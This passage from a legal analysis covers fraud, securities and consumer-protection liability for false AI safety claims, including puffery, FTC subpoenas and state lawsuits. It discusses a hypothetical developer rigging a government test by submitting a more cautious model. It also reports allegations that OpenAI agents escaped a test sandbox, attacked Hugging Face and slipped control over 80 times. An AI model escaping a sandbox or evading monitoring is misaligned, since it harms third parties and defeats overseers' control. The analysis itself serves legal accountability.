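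| The UK AI Security Institute | Fraud Act 2006, or conspiracy to defraud | 10 years in prison | Nobody meant to gain money or property, or to make an official act against a duty |
| A private evaluator whose report goes to a federal agency | § 1001, directly or through § 2(b) | 5 years in prison | The developer did not expect the report to reach the agency |
| A private evaluator whose report helps to sell the model | Wire fraud against the customers | 20 years in prison | The lie was not a means of getting the customers' money |
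| A private evaluator whose report goes no further | Breach of contract; SB 53 if the lie concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Damages; $1 million per violation | The contract made no promise of accuracy, and the statement was reasonable |

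## False safety claims to an AI company's customers and investors

A developer that deceives CAISI or a private evaluator usually gains only a favorable report. If it then uses the report to sell subscriptions or shares, it is taking people's money with a claim it knows is misleading, which can be wire fraud or securities fraud. Each carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have charged founders with lying about AI products, but the alleged lies concerned revenue and capability, and the closest cases about safety claims are civil.

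### From a rigged test to a sale

Suppose the developer that gave CAISI a specially cautious model, and claimed it was the release version, now puts the result in a sales presentation: "Federal testers found that our model gives hackers little help." A bank that wants a coding assistant for its staff reads this and signs a contract for $3 million a year.

The claim is literally true, because the testers did reach that conclusion. Literal truth might defeat a charge under § 1001, but wire fraud also covers half-truths, and the bank would naturally assume that CAISI had tested the model it was buying. The misleading statement to the bank is the fraud, and the false statement to CAISI is evidence of it. Because the bank is both the one deceived and the one that loses money, prosecutors avoid the question of whether the two must be the same, on which the appeals courts are divided.

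The payment is easy to prove, and since *Kousisis* it has been no defense that the assistant was worth its price. The connection between the claim and the payment is harder to prove, because a developer can sell a model that CAISI has never seen. Prosecutors would need evidence that the company used the test result to win the contract, such as an email in which the bank asked about security testing and the company sent the presentation. They would have a weaker case about a consumer who pays $20 a month, unless they could show that the company used the claim to get money from such consumers. An advertisement that made the claim would be better evidence of this than a sentence deep in a technical report.

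Intent could be the hardest part to prove. The sales staff may have believed the presentation. If the head of testing gave them the CAISI report knowing how they would use it, prosecutors could charge him with causing the false claim. But he may have wanted only to satisfy CAISI and never thought about customers. In that case, perhaps nobody intended to cheat the bank, even though the company's employees together knew all the relevant facts. Courts have generally been reluctant to find that a company intended to defraud by combining one employee's words with another's knowledge.

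### Do buyers pay for safety?

Volkswagen advertised its engines as "clean diesel", so it could hardly deny that emissions mattered to the sale. In AI, "safety" is a broader term. Some safeguards protect the customer, for example by stopping a model from leaking confidential files or obeying instructions hidden in an email, and businesses clearly pay for those. Others protect everyone else, as a car's pollution controls do, for example by making a model refuse to help with a biological weapon. Some customers would rather have a model that refuses less.

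The bank falls somewhere in between. It might worry that a dishonest employee could use the assistant to attack the bank's systems, or it might have chosen the assistant only for its coding ability. The Supreme Court has not decided how important a lie must be to the buyer. If the lie need only matter to this particular buyer, a written question from the bank about hacking would probably be enough. If it must concern something essential to the bargain, prosecutors would want a contract or bidding document that made the test result a condition. They would therefore have a stronger case with a business or government customer that asked about safety in writing than with ordinary subscribers.

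Investors are easier to treat as victims because a model's safety can affect the value of their shares, even if they don't care about safety for its own sake. A dangerous model can lead to lawsuits, a delayed release or new regulation. In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The law also covers shares sold privately, so a developer can commit securities fraud before it lists on a stock exchange.

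### When a promise of safety is specific enough to be false

"Puffery" is the courts' term for a boast too vague for anyone to rely on, and it cannot support a fraud charge. In Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). PPC Land quotes two of the statements at issue. OpenAI called safety "core to our mission", which looks like puffery. It also promised, in a LinkedIn advertisement aimed at parents, that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, which seems specific enough to rely on.

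The first statement would be hard to prove false, but a court could test the second by finding out what the protections were and whether they were always on. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. The company also said that its models had repeatedly urged the suspects in two shootings described in the lawsuit to seek real-world support.

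Prosecutors in a coal mining case brought criminal charges over a vague safety claim. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. As its share price fell, Massey told shareholders that it did not condone safety violations and would "strive to be in compliance" with all regulations. Prosecutors charged its chief executive, Don Blankenship, with securities fraud and false statements over that assurance, alleging that he knew the mine routinely broke the rules. In December 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor. Jurors did not explain their verdict, but a claim that a company will "strive" to comply is difficult to prove false beyond reasonable doubt.

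Civil regulators have had more success, including against two companies discussed earlier. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a Boeing safety review had already identified MCAS as a safety problem that needed fixing. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. Fiat Chrysler paid $9.5 million in 2020 over its statement that an internal audit had confirmed its vehicles met emissions rules. The audit had looked only for a particular kind of defeat device and had not reviewed overall compliance.

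The Fiat Chrysler case is the more useful one for AI, because developers also cite tests to support broad assurances. How easily prosecutors could prove such an assurance false depends on its wording:

| What the company claims | What would make it false or misleading | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Hardly anything | Puffery |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | The company did not believe it, or had no reasonable basis for it | It was an honest opinion |
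| "Outside evaluators found no serious risk" | The evaluators found one, or tested something else | The report does contain that conclusion |
| "The model refused 98% of hacking requests" | The real figure was lower, or came from a special version | The engineers measured it in good faith |
| "Our test environment has no internet access" | It did have access when the company made the claim | Nobody knew about the connection |

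A promise, such as a pledge not to release a model without certain safeguards, is fraudulent only if the company did not intend to keep it. Detailed promises can also be ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and that ambiguity might make a jury doubt that the company lied.

### Founders charged over false claims about AI

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have brought two prominent cases against founders of AI companies. Joanna Smith-Griffin founded AllHere, which built a chatbot for the Los Angeles school district. In November 2024 prosecutors announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, accusing her of cheating investors out of nearly $10 million. She allegedly told them in 2021 that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. The identity theft charge concerns an email account that she allegedly created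 in the name of the company's financial consultant and used to send an investor false figures.

In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. Nate's shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors, allegedly by telling them that the app worked without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger also allegedly restricted employees' access to a dashboard that showed the rate.

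These accounts come from the indictments, which are accusations, not findings. Still, the charges show that prosecutors can bring a case over a false claim about what a model can do without a law about AI. The case against Saniger is especially relevant because an app's automation rate is a technical measurement, like a model's refusal rate, and a secret dashboard is good evidence of what he knew.

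The cases against these two founders are weaker precedents for safety claims. Their companies' value was based on revenue and automation, so both obviously mattered to investors. A developer with billions of dollars in sales could argue that one bad safety result would not have changed anyone's decision to invest. Neither founder was accused of rigging an outside test, and neither case requires a court to decide when a safety claim is too vague to be false.

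### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Volkswagen over its "clean diesel" advertising, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

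A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean that the FTC believes a company broke the law. If the agency did bring a case, it would not have to prove intent. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, and the FTC's long-standing policy is to presume that claims about safety are material. The agency would therefore not have to argue over whether safety affects buyers' decisions.

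The agency used this power over an AI product in 2024, when it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons at school entrances. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. But those schools bought the scanners for safety, and most people buy chatbots for other reasons.

The inquiry also exposes the companies to questions from another federal agency. They may decline to tell CAISI about a safety incident, but they can't simply ignore a valid FTC subpoena, and a knowingly false answer to one could violate § 1001.

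### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Only the deception claim resembles the Volkswagen case, because the nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public and does not require a false statement.

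In the introduction to the complaint, the state summarizes the assurances that it considers misleading, without quoting OpenAI's own words:

- OpenAI ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight".
- It put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes, meaning isolated computer environments, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

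According to the state, OpenAI misled its customers and the public because it did not follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its sandboxes were too weak. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

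OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. California makes its allegations "on information and belief" and has yet to prove them. Pusateri's point about other labs may help OpenAI dispute the nuisance claim. It is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because OpenAI could still have falsely said it had solved a problem that other labs share.

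California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from those practices, and $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total penalty could be large if the judge counts each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing that hid the risks of its pelvic mesh implants.

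### What a prosecutor would have to add

| Case | State of mind | Connection to money | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's deception claim | None required | None required | More likely than not |
| FTC deception case | None required | The claim is likely to affect consumers' decisions | More likely than not |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | The scheme aims to obtain money or property | Beyond reasonable doubt |
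| Criminal securities fraud | Willfulness | The deception is connected with buying or selling securities | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The difference in the required state of mind could decide a case like California's. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Proof that OpenAI did either would help the state show that an assurance of constant oversight was misleading. A prosecutor would need proof that it ignored the signs, because an engineer who missed them did not know the assurance was false. OpenAI says it learned about the attack from Hugging Face, which helps the state show that the company's monitoring failed but would help the company defend against a fraud charge.

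A prosecutor would also need the exact wording and date of each assurance OpenAI gave, and evidence of what the people behind it knew that day. The 80 incidents would matter most if some happened before an assurance and the person who approved it had heard about them. The prosecutor would then have to connect the assurances to the money OpenAI received. OpenAI's promises about its sandboxes concern how it develops models, and a subscriber who uses ChatGPT to write emails may never have thought about them. A bank or an investor might have, especially if OpenAI described its sandboxes while negotiating a sale.

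Florida claims that OpenAI spent one week evaluating its GPT-4o model and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If that is true, Altman knew how short the testing was. To charge him with fraud, prosecutors would still need a statement that contradicted what he knew, such as a claim to customers that the company had finished all the testing its staff considered necessary.

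### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC describing its business and the main risks to it, and it cannot complete the sale until the statement takes effect. The registration statement is the closest thing in AI to Volkswagen's application for a certificate of conformity, because a company must file both with the federal government before it can take buyers' money. But the SEC does not decide whether the company's models are safe, or even whether its shares are a good investment.

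Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the company had to include. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Willfully making the false statement or omission is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and § 1001 may also apply.

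A developer can usually withhold a bad internal test result from CAISI, but it may have to disclose the same result to investors in a registration statement if the result reveals a serious risk to the business. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut the opinion's basis. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are effective" could therefore be liable if it did not mention that its own testers had recently broken them.

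Warnings can also mislead investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about the general risk of privacy failures after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that investors could sue, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Before an AI developer warns that its agents "could" escape a test environment, it should check whether any already have.

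Once the shares are trading, the company could also be liable for misleading statements outside its formal filings. Boeing's misleading statement about the 737 MAX was in a press release, and an AI developer's blog post or published safety report could also affect its share price. Public shareholders may have few other ways to hold Anthropic to account. Its founders and a trust will keep almost all of the voting power, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on its dual-class shares.

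Prosecutors could also justify a large criminal fine more easily if the company were listed on a stock market and had repeated the lie to shareholders than if it had lied only to CAISI. If the share price fell when the truth came out, they could estimate how much investors had overpaid and seek a fine of up to twice that loss. They would have to separate the lie's effect on the price from everything else that moved it, and count only people who bought while the lie was inflating the price. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a 1% fall would amount to billions.
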